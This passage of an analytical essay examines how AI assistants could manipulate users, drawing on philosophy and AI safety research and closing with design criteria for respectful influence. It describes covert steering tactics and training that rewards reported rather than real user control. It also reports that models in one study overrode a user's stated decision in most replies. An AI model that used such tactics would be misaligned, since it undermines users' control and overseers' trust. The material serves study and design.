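| Planted idea | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Fake sliders | Yes, as a deception | No | Yes | Yes |

Fewer cases count as manipulation under the bypassing account than under any other. Even the sliders, the most blatant trick of the five, do not count, because Ruth reasons quite well about how to set them, though from a false belief about what they do. Much of the persuasion that researchers have measured would not count either, because AI systems seem to persuade people largely by supplying facts. Facts engage people's reasoning, but whoever selects them can still steer the conclusion.

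The sliders are a problem for Susser and colleagues too. They treat deception as a kind of manipulation, but they count an influence as covert only if its target couldn't easily have discovered it. Ruth could easily have discovered this one by moving each slider from end to end. It would be odd to excuse the company because she didn't think to test its product.

Suppose the company sincerely believes that a low premium is best for every self-employed person. On Noggle's account, the ticked box and the one-sided arguments would then not be manipulative, and perhaps the planted idea wouldn't be either. The sliders still would be, because the company knows that the settings don't determine the plan. Noggle accepts this sort of result, and says that even a sincere racist who stirs up racial fear isn't acting manipulatively, although people can condemn him on other grounds. On Klenk's account,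 the ticked box would be manipulative even if the company were sincere, because a tick doesn't show Ruth any reason to prefer plan A.

Feeling free is not a defence on any of the four accounts. If a hidden influence had worked on Ruth, we would expect her to say that nobody pushed her, and her saying so reveals nothing about the company's standards or why it chose its methods. Her feeling isn't evidence of manipulation either, because she could feel just as free with the open adviser. The accounts differ on what would put things right. If the company told Ruth about its lean and how it was steering her, the influence would no longer be hidden. But on Klenk's account, the company would still be manipulating her if it still chose its methods only because they sell plan A.

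An influence can be manipulative without working. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and colleagues, argues that researchers have to test whether manipulative technology reduces people's autonomy. In the eight-week political experiment, for instance, the chatbot hid its aim but barely changed anyone's views. A manipulative influence also isn't necessarily wrong on balance. Susser and colleagues think placing healthy food at eye level is plausibly manipulative, but accept that a large enough benefit could justify it.

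### When nobody intended it

In the examples so far, the company had a plan, but an assistant may lean one way because of its training text without anyone at the company knowing. Susser and colleagues and Noggle all require manipulation to be intentional. Noggle even considers it an advantage of his account that at least one person, the manipulator, can always tell whether manipulation is taking place, but with a trained model there may be no such person.

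The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers an algorithm that tries out many versions of a website and keeps whichever increases sales. It might settle on a tactic that people would call manipulation if a human had chosen it. One response is that manipulation does not require intention. Another is that it does, so the algorithm either isn't manipulating or is doing so only in a looser sense. A third is to hold the designers responsible for not taking enough care. The philosopher Marcia Baron argues that recklessness is enough to make a person's influence manipulative, provided they aim to get their way. A developer who trains a model to win users' approval and never checks what it has learned to do would fit this description fairly well.

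Klenk explains manipulation by function instead of intention. A website that makes subscriptions hard to cancel has the function of locking people in, even if no individual designer meant it to. The function of YouTube's recommendation system is to keep people watching, not to show them reasons to watch the videos it selects. On Klenk's account, such a system can manipulate people even though it has no intentions.

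Klenk acknowledges that the account could cover too much. If training shapes an assistant's replies to win approval, perhaps everything it writes is manipulative. But people often approve of an answer because it gives good reasons, in which case training also favours giving reasons. A developer could check whether the model still gives reasons when a reply without them would get a higher rating.

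An accidental lean may have no function. The Greenfields agent, for example, nearly always chose the same options even when nobody had assigned it a side. If that pattern was only a by-product of the training text, it would not clearly count as manipulation under any of the four accounts. Yet it could reduce the analysts' control as much as a deliberate lean of the same strength. A company that checks its assistant only for manipulation would miss such a lean.

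### Looking for manipulation in a model

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, suggest incentive, intent, covertness and harm as signs of manipulation. They focus on systems that influence people in ways the designers never intended, and discuss how researchers could observe each sign.

A model has an *incentive* to change a user if doing so would increase its reward in training. Researchers can look for incentives by diagramming the causes and effects in the training process and checking for a path from the model's output, through the user's state of mind, to the reward. If users rate their conversations, one such path goes from the assistant's reply to a user's feeling of being in charge, and then to the rating. An incentive doesn't prove manipulation, because the model may never learn to act on it. A model can also learn to manipulate without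 such an incentive, by imitating characters in novels. But incentives are especially useful to look for because developers can often remove the path before training begins.

A model has *intent* in this sense if its behaviour makes sense as the result of reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects some objective, which doesn't require consciousness. One way to test for intent is to change the situation and see whether the model adapts to keep its influence. The idea-planting assistant avoids the subject of Ruth's knee because it would lead her to plan B. Researchers could change the plans so that only A covers knee surgery. If the assistant then starts asking about her knee, it is probably choosing its questions to lead her to A. If it still avoids the subject, that may just be a habit.

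*Covertness* is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change her. Asking users whether the system influenced them is unreliable, because they may misunderstand it and the question itself may prompt them to say yes. Researchers could instead measure how well people understand the system, for instance by asking Ruth what it would recommend to a woman who wants wide cover.

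Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably has to be covert. In their view, someone who knows about an influence has been persuaded if they meaningfully assent to it and coerced if they don't. The guilt trip doesn't fit this classification. Janice knew what her father was doing and may not have assented to it, but she could still have gone to New York, so "coercion" seems too strong.

The last mark is *harm*. On one definition that Carroll and colleagues discuss, an action harms a person if she would have been better off without it. To apply this definition, we have to decide what would have happened otherwise. Ruth might have used no assistant, a competitor's assistant, or one that picked plans at random, and each comparison could give a different answer. Because both of her plans are defensible, an assistant could also have the other three marks and leave her no worse off. It would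 then harm her only if losing control over the decision is itself a harm, which is a moral judgement that no measurement can settle.

### Agreeing to be steered

People sometimes ask to be influenced. Suppose Ruth signs up with a fitness assistant because she wants a stronger knee and knows that she gives up easily. She tells it to use whatever works. It chooses its reminders, questions and praise for their effect on her, without explaining its choices.

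*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covert steering towards an objective hidden from the user. Ruth chose the objective, so by this definition the coach doesn't manipulate her, however well it hides its methods. Carroll and colleagues also think people can meaningfully consent to influence, for example by asking a recommender system to get them to learn more mathematics.

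Renzo is stricter, arguing that manipulating someone towards a goal she already has still fails to treat her as free to choose whether and how to pursue it. This objection is convincing if she never asked for help. But Ruth chose to pursue her goal with help when she signed up, much like the man who gave his partner the key to the candy cabinet. It is harder to know which methods she agreed to.

One version of the coach asks Ruth every morning where she would like to be able to walk again, because the question gets her to exercise. Another tells her, falsely, that most people who skip a week end up needing surgery. She gave both the same general consent. With either one, her knee is stronger after three months and she is glad she used it. But if she learned how they worked, she would probably accept the question and be furious about the lie.

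Consent given beforehand can't be a product of the coach's influence. It can also be fairly specific. Carroll and colleagues suggest that Meta could ask people how much time they would like to spend on Facebook next month and take the answer into account in its recommendations. But Ruth can't foresee every message a coach will compose, and she is unlikely to read a long list of possible tactics. Her general agreement is best understood as covering only methods she could reasonably have expected, and only until she withdraws it.

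Carroll and colleagues also suggest asking people whether they approve of a change once it has happened. By then, Ruth has experienced the coaching and doesn't have to imagine it. However, she may be judging the result rather than the method, since she would enjoy having a stronger knee however she got it. The influence may also have produced her approval.

The third test is whether she would object if she learned how the influence worked. It resembles Breakey's "sunlight test", which a practice fails if it can't work when the other person understands and consents to it. But she might accept an influence that only works in secret, or object to one that works in the open. A surprise party depends on secrecy, yet few guests complain about it afterwards. A default can keep its effect after disclosure, and Ruth may still resent that the company chose it for the commission. Her objection is the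 better guide to whether an influence respected her, because an influence that still works after disclosure may just be hard to resist.

A company shouldn't decide on its users' behalf whether its assistant's influence is manipulative. It could pick users at random after they have made a decision, explain how the assistant influenced them, and ask whether they object. It should describe the method before revealing which option the assistant favoured, or people who already preferred that option may see nothing to complain about. Even then, someone with little confidence in her own judgement may object to nothing. The test also assumes that users' standards haven't changed, but after months of coaching, a user may not object to a method she would have refused on the first day.

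## When an assistant changes what its user wants

Months of coaching by an assistant can change what a user wants from a decision, as well as which methods she will accept. It is then unclear whether a measure of control should use her priorities from before the coaching or after it.

Suppose Ruth first values plan A at 1 and plan B at 2. Over a few weeks of conversation, the assistant could make her dread monthly bills so much that she values A at 5, while B stays at 2. If the company scores the assistant on how satisfied she is afterwards, it scores 2 if it leaves her alone, because she picks B, and 5 if it steers her to A. If the company uses the values she started with, the assistant still scores 2 for B but only 1 for A, so steering her would lower its score.

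Now suppose that nobody steers her. She learns from the assistant that her knee surgeon has left plan B's network and joined plan A's, so she comes to value A at 5.

| Whose values set the score | She picks B, unchanged | She picks A after steering | She picks A after learning about her surgeon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth's later values | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Ruth's first values | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Neither rule distinguishes between the last two columns. Scoring by the user's later values rewards both steering and learning, while scoring by the user's first values counts both as a loss. Under the second rule, an assistant would score higher if it said nothing about the surgeon.

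The measure of user control has the same problem. Suppose 50 users start out wanting low cost and 50 wanting wide cover. The assistant persuades 40 of those who wanted wide cover to care more about cost, and everyone then picks the plan that fits their current priority. Measured against those new priorities, user control is 1, the maximum. Measured against the original ones, it is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, because A is now chosen by 100% of the people who wanted low cost and 80% of those who wanted wide cover. Asking users about their priorities before the conversation therefore detects the steering, but the result would also be 0.2 if the 40 had changed their minds because they learned something true and important.

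### A model in which wants can change

Engineers usually describe an AI system's task as a Markov decision process, in which the system acts, the situation changes, and a fixed reward function scores the result. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) adds the user's cognitive state, meaning anything that affects how she evaluates events, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change this state, and each state has its own reward function. The same event can therefore get different scores depending on the user's state, and the designer has to choose between them.

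Let R(θ) be the reward function of a person in state θ, and let θₜ be her state at step t, from 0 to the end of the process at H. Three of the possible objectives are:

- Real-time reward: score each step with R(θₜ), her values at that moment.
- Final reward: score every step with R(θ_H), her values at the end.
- Initial reward: score every step with R(θ₀), her values at the start.

In one of the paper's examples, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob would rate the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a believer who rates each later one at +100. Under real-time reward, the second exposure cancels the loss, and the system has a net gain from the third onward. Under final reward, a single exposure produces a gain, because only Bob's ratings as a believer count.

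Initial reward protects Bob if he starts out as a sceptic. If he starts out as a believer, the system keeps him one, and would pull him back if he began to doubt. Initial reward can also give an assistant a reason to influence its user. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet. An assistant that serves this ambition will push him to become one, although he will hate the life once he has it. So scoring by first values removes the reason to steer Ruth only because she can get what she first wanted without changing as a person.

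Making a system plan less far ahead doesn't reliably help either. It rules out influence that takes a long time to benefit the system, but clickbait gets clicks immediately and loses the user's trust only later, so a short-sighted system has a stronger incentive to use it.

The paper compares eight objectives and finds that each either encourages influence that people may not want or is too cautious to be practical. The most cautious objective allows an action only if every version of the person that could come about would rate its outcome at least as highly as the outcome of the system doing nothing. If Ruth would have chosen B without the conversation about her surgeon, this rule forbids that conversation, because today's Ruth rates A lower than B.

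These toy examples use invented numbers, but they show that each objective can fail. They also suggest that better mathematics may not solve the problem. Carroll and colleagues point out that one can retell Bob's story with the same numbers so that the influence seems good for him. The same is true of the table of Ruth's values, which doesn't show whether she was frightened or informed.

### Rewarding the report

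In training on human feedback, people usually judge a reply after reading it. Carroll and colleagues therefore consider this training close to optimizing "final reward", which scores an interaction by the preferences the person has at the end. If a reply changes readers' minds, they rate it by their new views, so a model may learn to win approval by flattering people, sounding authoritative or hiding information. The comparison depends on some simplifications, but it would help explain why users tend to approve of potentially disempowering exchanges at the time, although their approval could have other causes.

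A company that worried about this might ask users after each conversation how far the decision was their own, from 0 to 10, and train the assistant to raise that rating. The training would reward the control users report, which can differ from the control they have. Suppose the open adviser gives its users a control of 0.8 but gets an average rating of 7, because they can see that it influenced them. The idea-planting assistant gives its users a control of 0.3 and gets a 9. Training would then favour planting ideas, which would raise the company's ratings while reducing users' control.

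The rating can also rise because the user's standards have changed. What Ruth counts as her own decision is part of her cognitive state, so it can shift like her other values. After a year of accepting suggestions, she may think that deciding just means pressing the final button. She would then be sincere in giving the assistant a 9, so asking her to be more honest wouldn't help.

*Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew, 2023) gives a similar warning about much more powerful AI. A person's sense of agency lets her tell when someone else moves her arm, but not when someone else has shaped her goals, so an AI system could take away people's real power over their lives while they still feel in control.

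They go further and argue that systems built to do what people intend will end up changing those intentions, because simple, predictable people are easier to satisfy. They call this a necessary result of optimisation, but their evidence, which consists of conceptual arguments and small simulations, can't support so strong a claim. In the simulations, an AI could change people's values drastically even when its influence was ten to a hundred times weaker than other influences. This shows how small effects could build up over many interactions if nothing pushed the other way.

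### Byrnes's case against a definition

The company could try to reward counsel and penalise manipulation, but Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* that nobody knows how to state the difference precisely enough. He is concerned with future AI that works somewhat like a human brain and is far more capable than people. A definition for such a system has to hold even when the system tries to satisfy its wording while evading its purpose. The philosophical accounts of manipulation weren't written for that, since they rely on words like "weakness" and "indifferent" that the system would have to interpret.

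Byrnes suspects that no suitable definition exists, because of how people ordinarily draw the distinction. If Bob lies to Ahmed about what a button does and Ahmed presses it, people trace the event back to Bob's will and no further, because they think of a will as a cause that has no cause itself. Byrnes believes this idea arises because we can't predict other people in detail, and we mistake our own surprise for something inherently unpredictable in them. When we find an explanation for what someone wants or does, their will seems to play a smaller part. For example, a woman who learns that her empty stomach releases a hormone that makes her want food may feel a little like the hormone's puppet.

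A system that predicted people very well could explain nearly everything they did in this way. It would represent Ruth's choice as the product of her upbringing, her knee and the system's last message. Byrnes compares this to balancing a pile of rocks, where it makes no sense to ask whether you are letting the pile be itself. He therefore expects the idea of manipulation to fade as a system's predictions improve.

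Byrnes also notices that people tend to say "counsel" for influence they like and "manipulation" for influence they don't. People who are good at changing others' desires mostly use the skill and describe it kindly, as the title *How to Win Friends and Influence People* does. He fears that an AI with a goal of its own would do the same, shifting people's norms towards the goal a little at a time and calling each step helpful advice.

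The diagnosis about free will is the weaker part of this argument. A commenter on Byrnes's post describes deception, without mentioning free will, as one agent causing another to have false beliefs, which the other then acts on in a way that serves the first agent's preferences. Byrnes answers that ideas about free will influence how people think even when they don't mention them. But he also explains that he included the diagnosis mainly to make readers take seriously the possibility that no definition exists. The main support for his conclusion is that the proposed definitions don't work.

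### Comparing Ruth with another Ruth

*Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) proposes a research programme to develop AI whose only aim is to empower a particular person to guide and correct it. Such an AI must not manipulate that person, or it could arrange to receive whatever instructions it liked. Harms had earlier suggested, as a stopgap, penalising any difference between the person's values and what they would have been if the AI had done nothing. He admitted that this would discourage the AI even from talking about the history of philosophy.

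Byrnes objected that plain facts can change what people want. Harms replied that the penalty applies to basic values, not to plans. An AI may tell him the shop is closed, so that he stays at home, but it shouldn't change how much he cares about pigs by telling him intense stories about their suffering. Byrnes then conceded that he might have overstated the objection.

This distinction resolves the surgeon case. Ruth presumably has a basic value, which is treatment by someone she trusts at a price she can afford, and the plans matter to her only as ways to get it. The news about the surgeon then changes her plan but not her values, and A is now worth 5 even by her original values. The distinction is less useful if a conversation changes how much she fears debt. The penalty would be the same whether she picked up the fear from the assistant or thought properly about debt for the first time.

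Doing nothing is not a neutral standard either. Without the assistant, Ruth might have spent November watching an insurer's frightening advertisements. An assistant that calmed her down would move her away from what she would otherwise have wanted, so Harms's rule would penalise it even though it helped her.

Another proposal compares Ruth with an idealised Ruth who has unlimited time and good conditions to reflect. Influence is counsel if it moves her towards the conclusions the idealised Ruth would reach, and manipulation if it moves her away from them. This allows for learning and explains why people welcome some changes in themselves. But Byrnes doubts that the result of endless reflection is well defined, since a person given infinite time might go mad, and he has no idea how to train a system to aim for something so abstract. The test also depends only on what Ruth ends up choosing,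 so an assistant could pass by terrifying her into the choice the idealised Ruth would make.

Abram Demski, another researcher, suggests asking whether she regards the change as legitimate. People usually trust their future opinions more than their present ones because they expect to have learned something, except when they expect to be drunk or deceived. Many people refuse heroin even though they know they would enjoy it and want more, because they don't accept that way of changing what they want. Demski's test considers how her wants change as well as what they become, so it would rule out the terrifying assistant. Byrnes finds the word "legitimate" helpful but thinks it refers to a complicated set of human wishes, not a precise concept.

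### An assistant with no stake in the answer

Perhaps the assistant shouldn't try to change what Ruth wants. It would give her relevant information and have no preference about what she ends up wanting. Byrnes thinks this idea fits ordinary intuitions well, and it also has a technical version.

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) starts from a diagram of causes. In Ruth's case, the advice affects her satisfaction along two paths, one through the plan she gets and one through her values. The designers mark her values as "delicate", meaning that it is hard to specify what they should be and easy to do harm by deliberately changing them. When they calculate the reward, they replace her actual values with an estimate of what they would have been if the assistant had taken some default action, so the assistant gets no credit for any effect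 that passes through her values.

If the calculation keeps Ruth's values at 1 and 2, the simulated Ruth picks B and the assistant earns 2 whatever it does to the real Ruth, which would add a row of 2s to the table. The assistant gets no reward for steering her and, unlike under the rule that used her first values, no penalty when she learns. The designers could also leave her factual beliefs out of the delicate part, so that the assistant would still earn credit for correcting her mistake about the network.

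Under this method, people can still change, and the agent responds when they do. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that earns a reward for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The reward is 1 by the long path and 10 by the short path, but a person is standing on the short path, and the agent could push him into the river. A standard agent pushes him. An agent trained with his position marked as delicate takes the long path, but if he falls in by accident, it takes the short one. Similarly, if Ruth's sister persuaded her that A was worth 5, the assistant would take her new values as given and help her get A.

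However, an assistant can still change what its user wants after the incentive to do so is removed. Farquhar and colleagues also tested their method on a simulated recommendation system whose users grew more interested in whatever topics it showed them. The method slowed the drift in their interests without much loss of accuracy, but the drift continued, and even random recommendations caused some. The method is safe only if the delicate part, here what the user wants, is stable enough that side effects are unlikely to do harm. The preferences of someone who hasn't made up her mind are not very stable, since just hearing about plan A first may affect them. An assistant can also favor one plan without any incentive, if it picked up that lean by accident from its training text.

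The designers also need to observe people's values and estimate how those values would have developed under the default action, which raises the problem of the advertisements again.

### The explainer who cares

Byrnes rejects indifference for another reason. He wants future AI to discover important things and explain them to people, and he doesn't think anyone can explain something new and unintuitive without caring whether the listener understands. A good explainer is like a "disagreeable nerd" who notices you are confused and keeps trying to set you straight. That explainer is trying to change your beliefs, and what people want depends heavily on what they believe.

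Ruth's case shows what he means. Suppose she thinks a deductible is a fee for making a claim late. An indifferent assistant would state the correct definition once. A better one would notice that her next question made no sense, work through an example with her own figures, and check again that she understood. Its persistence might well change which plan she wants.

One commenter suggests that the AI should aim for people to understand the evidence and arguments fully, but not to reach any particular conclusion. The assistant could keep explaining until Ruth can work out that plan A would cost her $3,720 in a year without care and $10,720 in a year with an operation, while plan B would cost her $6,240 and $7,740. It would get no credit for which plan she chose. This seems a good answer for questions with a modest number of relevant facts. But somebody has to decide which facts Ruth must understand,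 and the idea-planting assistant steered her by choosing what to bring up. Another commenter notes that a sincere believer in a conspiracy theory is just as keen for people to understand it.

Another suggestion in the comments is to ask whether the outcome depends on the person. If an AI's goal is for everyone to love pink ponies, it will tailor its arguments to each listener, and we can predict where every conversation will end without knowing the listener, which we couldn't do with counsel. This test is close to the measure of user control, and it would expose an assistant that led everyone to plan A. It works less well when there is a right answer, since good teachers also bring very different students to the same conclusion. An assistant could also pass the test by making each user's existing fears worse, because the outcomes would then vary from person to person.

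### Leaving it to human judgement

If no definition works, an AI could learn from many examples which interactions people consider good and bad, and avoid the bad ones. Potham and Harms plan to teach language models their own concept in a similar way, with collections of examples and counterexamples. Several of Byrnes's commenters think human judgement would draw the line well enough. One proposes telling the AI not to do anything to you that you would consider manipulation, and to report any borderline case so that you can decide.

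Byrnes replies that this returns him to his original problem, because it relies on judgement that an AI with other goals could gradually shift. A second commenter says he wouldn't want an AI to promote pink ponies by whatever methods his future self would fail to recognise as manipulation. To an outsider, that would be severe manipulation, even if nobody in the conversation objected. Byrnes adds in a footnote that people should judge an influence before it can affect how they judge it.

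That helps with a single user. In January, Ruth could judge the kind of conversation she might have in June, or strangers who have never used the assistant could judge it for her. The approach helps less if an assistant has hundreds of millions of users, because after a few years there may be few strangers left whose standards the assistant hasn't influenced.

### Reasons to think the distinction is real

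John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, answers Byrnes with an argument about how minds work. A general intelligence probably solves a large problem by splitting it into smaller ones and giving each to some part of itself. A part could often do its job better by taking over the others to work on its problem. If the parts did this all the time, the mind couldn't solve anything complicated. So any general intelligence must have some way to stop its parts from manipulating one another. This suggests that a natural concept of non-manipulation exists, even though nobody can state it yet.

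Byrnes doubts that the parts are so separate. Someone who needs to dry a wool sweater in ten minutes still keeps in mind that she wants to look nice that evening, so she doesn't ruin it in a hot dryer. According to a follow-up comment, people do lose sight of their larger goals when they get caught up in a smaller one, so whatever protects those goals is imperfect.

Even if Wentworth is right, the concept may not apply to Ruth. The parts of a mind serve a common goal, which determines what each part should leave alone. Ruth shares no such goal with a company that earns more from plan A. Wentworth calls the argument "frustratingly non-constructive", because it gives a reason to look for a definition without supplying one.

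A compatibilist can challenge Byrnes more directly. Compatibilists think people can act freely even if everything they do has a cause, as long as the causes work in the right way. In one version, closely related to guidance control, a choice is a person's own if it comes from a process that responds to reasons. Counsel works through that process, while manipulation bypasses it or gives it false information.

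This distinction holds even if a system can predict its user perfectly. A mathematics teacher who is certain that a good student will accept a proof isn't manipulating him by showing it to him, because he would have rejected a faulty one. Likewise, suppose a system can predict that Ruth will switch to plan A if it tells her that her surgeon has left plan B. An honest system tells her this only if it is true, so her choice still depends on the facts, whereas a dishonest one tells her whether or not it is true.

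This is a good reply to the claim that manipulation is a confused idea, but Byrnes's practical problem remains, because an assistant can still steer people with selected truths. Compatibilists also need a standard for good reasons, which is hard to supply when basic values change. Someone who starts to care more about pigs after hearing true stories about them may have responded to a reason or given in to pressure, and people who disagree about how much pigs matter will probably disagree about which.

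A system could also understand the distinction perfectly and have no motive to respect it. That is a serious problem for the AI Byrnes has in mind, which would search for every gap in a definition. He offers no opinion on language models like those behind today's assistants. A company can see that it shouldn't sell the fake sliders without a definition that covers every case.

### Making agency the aim

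Mitelut and colleagues propose that AI systems should treat preserving human agency as an aim in its own right, separate from doing what people ask, and should not rely on people's intentions at all. They define agency as having worthwhile goals available in the future and being able to achieve them. To score it, they value each goal by how much it would contribute to long-term wellbeing and how achievable it is, then add up the values.

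Suppose Ruth has three goals worth 4, 3 and 3, a total of 10. The assistant considers an action that would raise the first to 9 and cut the others to 1 each. The total would rise to 11, although two of her goals would have nearly disappeared. To stop a large gain from hiding such losses, Mitelut and colleagues multiply any goal that has lost value by a penalty factor. If the factor is 0.2, the action counts as a loss:

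9 + (0.2 × 1) + (0.2 × 1) = 9.4

The formula needs work because it penalizes small drops too heavily. With the same factor, a goal that slipped from 3 to 2.9 would count for only 0.58, as if Ruth had almost lost it.

Because the values depend on wellbeing, an assistant can't raise this score just by making Ruth want plan A, which is an advantage over scoring her satisfaction or her sense of control. But someone has to decide which goals are good for her. Mitelut and colleagues expect AI systems to make more and more of these evaluations, since people won't be able to foresee the effects of very complex actions. They suggest checking proposed actions against basic human rights as a practical start. This check would rule out some terrible actions, but it wouldn't settle how much Ruth should fear debt. The system would make much of that judgement, even though its influence was the original worry.

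The score also has the same weakness as empowerment. It counts the goals open to Ruth but doesn't measure how she comes to choose among them, so the assistant that plants ideas might lose no points.

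## Design criteria for respectful steering

A company can check how its insurance assistant treats people even if nobody can define manipulation precisely enough to train a far more capable AI on the definition. The seven criteria below are meant only for such checks. They apply to decisions with more than one defensible option, such as Ruth's.

1. The assistant discloses its lean when it advises.
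2. It gives the best case for the alternative.
3. It asks for the user's view first where values decide.
4. Refusing its advice and reversing a choice are cheap, and both really work.
5. Neither the assistant nor its provider gains from the direction of the choice, or the provider discloses the gain.
6. Controls do what they appear to do.
7. The influence that users report matches the influence that researchers measure.

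### Disclosing the lean and arguing the other side

The first criterion excludes the one-sided assistant and the idea-planting one. An assistant could satisfy it by saying, "I favour plan A, mainly because of the premium." The company could test an assistant by asking it about the same two plans several hundred times, varying the wording and the order, and comparing its recommendations with what it discloses. The assistant would fail if it recommended A in 90% of runs but called itself neutral.

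An agent that works alone for an hour also makes many choices that it never presents to the user as advice. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026) describes Sidecar, a tool that shows users cards listing the choices an agent made without instructions, such as which formula to use.

A disclosure takes only a few seconds to read, but experiments on disclosed nudges suggest that it won't reduce the assistant's influence much on average. Ruth also needs something to weigh against the recommendation, which the second criterion is meant to provide.

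That criterion rules out a token case for plan B, such as a remark that some people like the extra cover. To test for this, a company could mix the assistant's arguments for B with arguments written by brokers who prefer B, then ask other brokers which ones they would use. If they consistently reject the assistant's arguments, the assistant isn't giving the best case for B.

In *Agentic Path Maps*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of showing alternative analyses to 48 people who knew some statistics. Each participant considered two research questions, including whether having children affects how often people have extramarital affairs. For each question, they gave an estimate, looked at AI-generated results and gave a new estimate. For one question they saw a single analysis, which the researchers had picked because its result was at one extreme of nine defensible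 analyses. For the other they saw three or all nine analyses, along with the choices that distinguished them.

The researchers measured how much weight people gave to the extreme result. Someone who starts at 0, sees a result of 10 and ends at 6 has given it a weight of 0.6. Showing alternatives reduced the weight by about 0.28 on average, which would leave that person at 3.2. People rarely thought of alternatives unprompted. When asked what they would try next, only six of the 48 named a specific different variable or model.

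An ordinary agent wouldn't usually pick the most extreme analysis, so the benefit may be smaller in practice. The estimates also had no correct answer, so ending up nearer the middle wasn't necessarily an improvement. But the experiment suggests that people need to see the alternatives, not just be free to ask for them.

People spent about 138 seconds longer on the display and found the material somewhat more complex, though two-thirds preferred it. Showing nine analyses seemed only slightly more beneficial than showing three, so an assistant comparing 30 insurance plans might do well to argue for two or three. It shouldn't invent a strong case for a plan that is plainly worse, since that would mislead the user too.

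### Asking before advising

Ruth's choice depends partly on how much she dreads a large bill, so the assistant should ask her about that before it recommends anything. Even the open adviser, as originally described, fails the third criterion because it recommended plan A without asking what mattered to her, but it would pass if it asked that one question first.

KIberblick reports that the Greenfields researchers similarly suggested that agents ask for the user's own assessment first or give the best argument for each option. The site adds that people can note which way they lean before they write a prompt. A reviewer could test an assistant by counting how often it asks about priorities before its first recommendation. Because the idea-planting assistant also asked plenty of questions, the reviewer would also need to vary the answers and see whether the recommendation changes.

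Asking people to decide before they see advice is a form of *cognitive forcing*, which means interrupting them so that they think before accepting a suggestion. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this with AI advice in an experiment with 199 people, reported in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). Some had to decide first, some had to wait for the AI's suggestion and some saw it only on request. These designs reduced overreliance more than simple explanations of the suggestions did, but people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most.

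More recent evidence shows that people often abandon a choice they have already stated. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026), 455 people made eight decisions about personal finance. Each decision had two good options and at least two poor ones, and participants always chose before the AI responded. On the last two decisions, the AI recommended a good option they hadn't chosen. Among participants who had received advice every time, self-rated experts switched to the recommended option 38% of the time, and the others switched 73% of the time.

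Some participants had first chosen a poor option and were right to switch. Others gave up one good option for another, as Ruth would if an assistant talked her out of plan B. No group saw the advice before choosing, so the experiment can't show how much it helps to ask people for their choice before advising them.

The study's main aim was to test an assistant that sometimes withholds advice. A second group read that the AI would advise only when its input was judged beneficial. The AI then gave them no advice on two of the earlier decisions. On the last two decisions, self-rated experts in this group accepted its advice 53% of the time, up from 38%. Acceptance among the others fell from 73% to 68%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Wolczynski and colleagues suggest that experts became more receptive because they had less advice to reconcile with their own judgement.

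That could help if experts are ignoring good advice, but it is a poor remedy for steering. An assistant doesn't influence a decision it says nothing about, but its silence here seems to have made confident people easier to influence later. The researchers also chose at random when the assistant stayed silent, so participants had less reason to trust the remaining advice than the instructions suggested.

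Asking first takes the user a little time, and she may not have a view yet. If she doesn't, the assistant can explain what the choice depends on before asking again.

### Refusing and changing course

The fourth criterion excludes an assistant that answers each of a user's refusals with another half-hour of questions. It also excludes one that appears to accept a user's change of mind but doesn't act on it, which is harder to notice.

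*When History Overrides Intent* reports an experiment in which 360 people managed an imaginary $10,000 investment in a start-up. They worked with a scripted AI assistant on a letter supporting the company. Later in the story, the company's lead backer withdrew $6,000, and participants asked the assistant for a letter cancelling their own investment.

When the assistant wrote a letter cancelling the investment, 88% of people sent it. For another group, it wrote a letter that only suspended the investment, without pointing out the difference, and 75% sent it. This group gave the assistant's attempts to change their minds ratings about as low as those from people whose assistant had obeyed. Of the 45 people who sent the suspension letter, 11 said afterwards that they wanted to cancel.

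The other 34 said they wanted to suspend the investment, but they were asked only after they had sent the letter, so they may have adjusted their intention to fit what they had done. The scenario had also assigned everyone the decision to cancel. Even among people whose assistant obeyed, 43% later said they preferred suspension, so many participants had no firm intention to override.

Real models made similar substitutions in another part of the study. Six models helped a simulated founder consider taking a company public. The founder then decided to keep it private and asked for an email telling the board. Only 9 of 90 replies carried out that decision. In 45 the model withheld the email, and in 36 it wrote one that announced a pause or delay instead.

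The paper recommends letting users revise earlier directions without first correcting the assistant's picture of them. It also recommends that the assistant tell users, outside the document, about any important departure from their instructions and ask them to approve it. The experiment didn't test either remedy. The closest condition was an assistant that asked permission to give its view before writing the letter. Every letter sent in that group was a faithful cancellation, but only 61% of people sent one, about the same as when the assistant openly resisted.

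A company could test this criterion by giving the assistant an instruction, reversing it, and checking whether the result matches the latest instruction. It could also count the steps a user needs to refuse. *ComBodied Agents* (2026) proposes measuring whether an agent accepts refusals, and argues that good average performance shouldn't compensate for severe failures of consent or reversibility. That seems right, since a user who can't get out of a bad plan isn't helped by other users being able to.

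Some obstacles to reversing a choice are outside the company's control, such as an enrolment deadline, and the assistant should mention these before the user commits. Users may also want a choice to be harder to reverse. *When History Overrides Intent* describes a programmer who wanted to learn and told an assistant not to write complete code. When the programmer later asked for it, the assistant declined, and the programmer was delighted. The assistant was right to decline because it was following the programmer's own earlier instruction.

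### Commissions and working controls

The fifth criterion rules out an assistant that favours plan A because of an undisclosed commission. An auditor could trace the payments, then switch which plan pays more in a test copy of the assistant and see whether its recommendations change. If they don't, the assistant may not be responding to commissions, but the company still has a reason to change its recommendations later.

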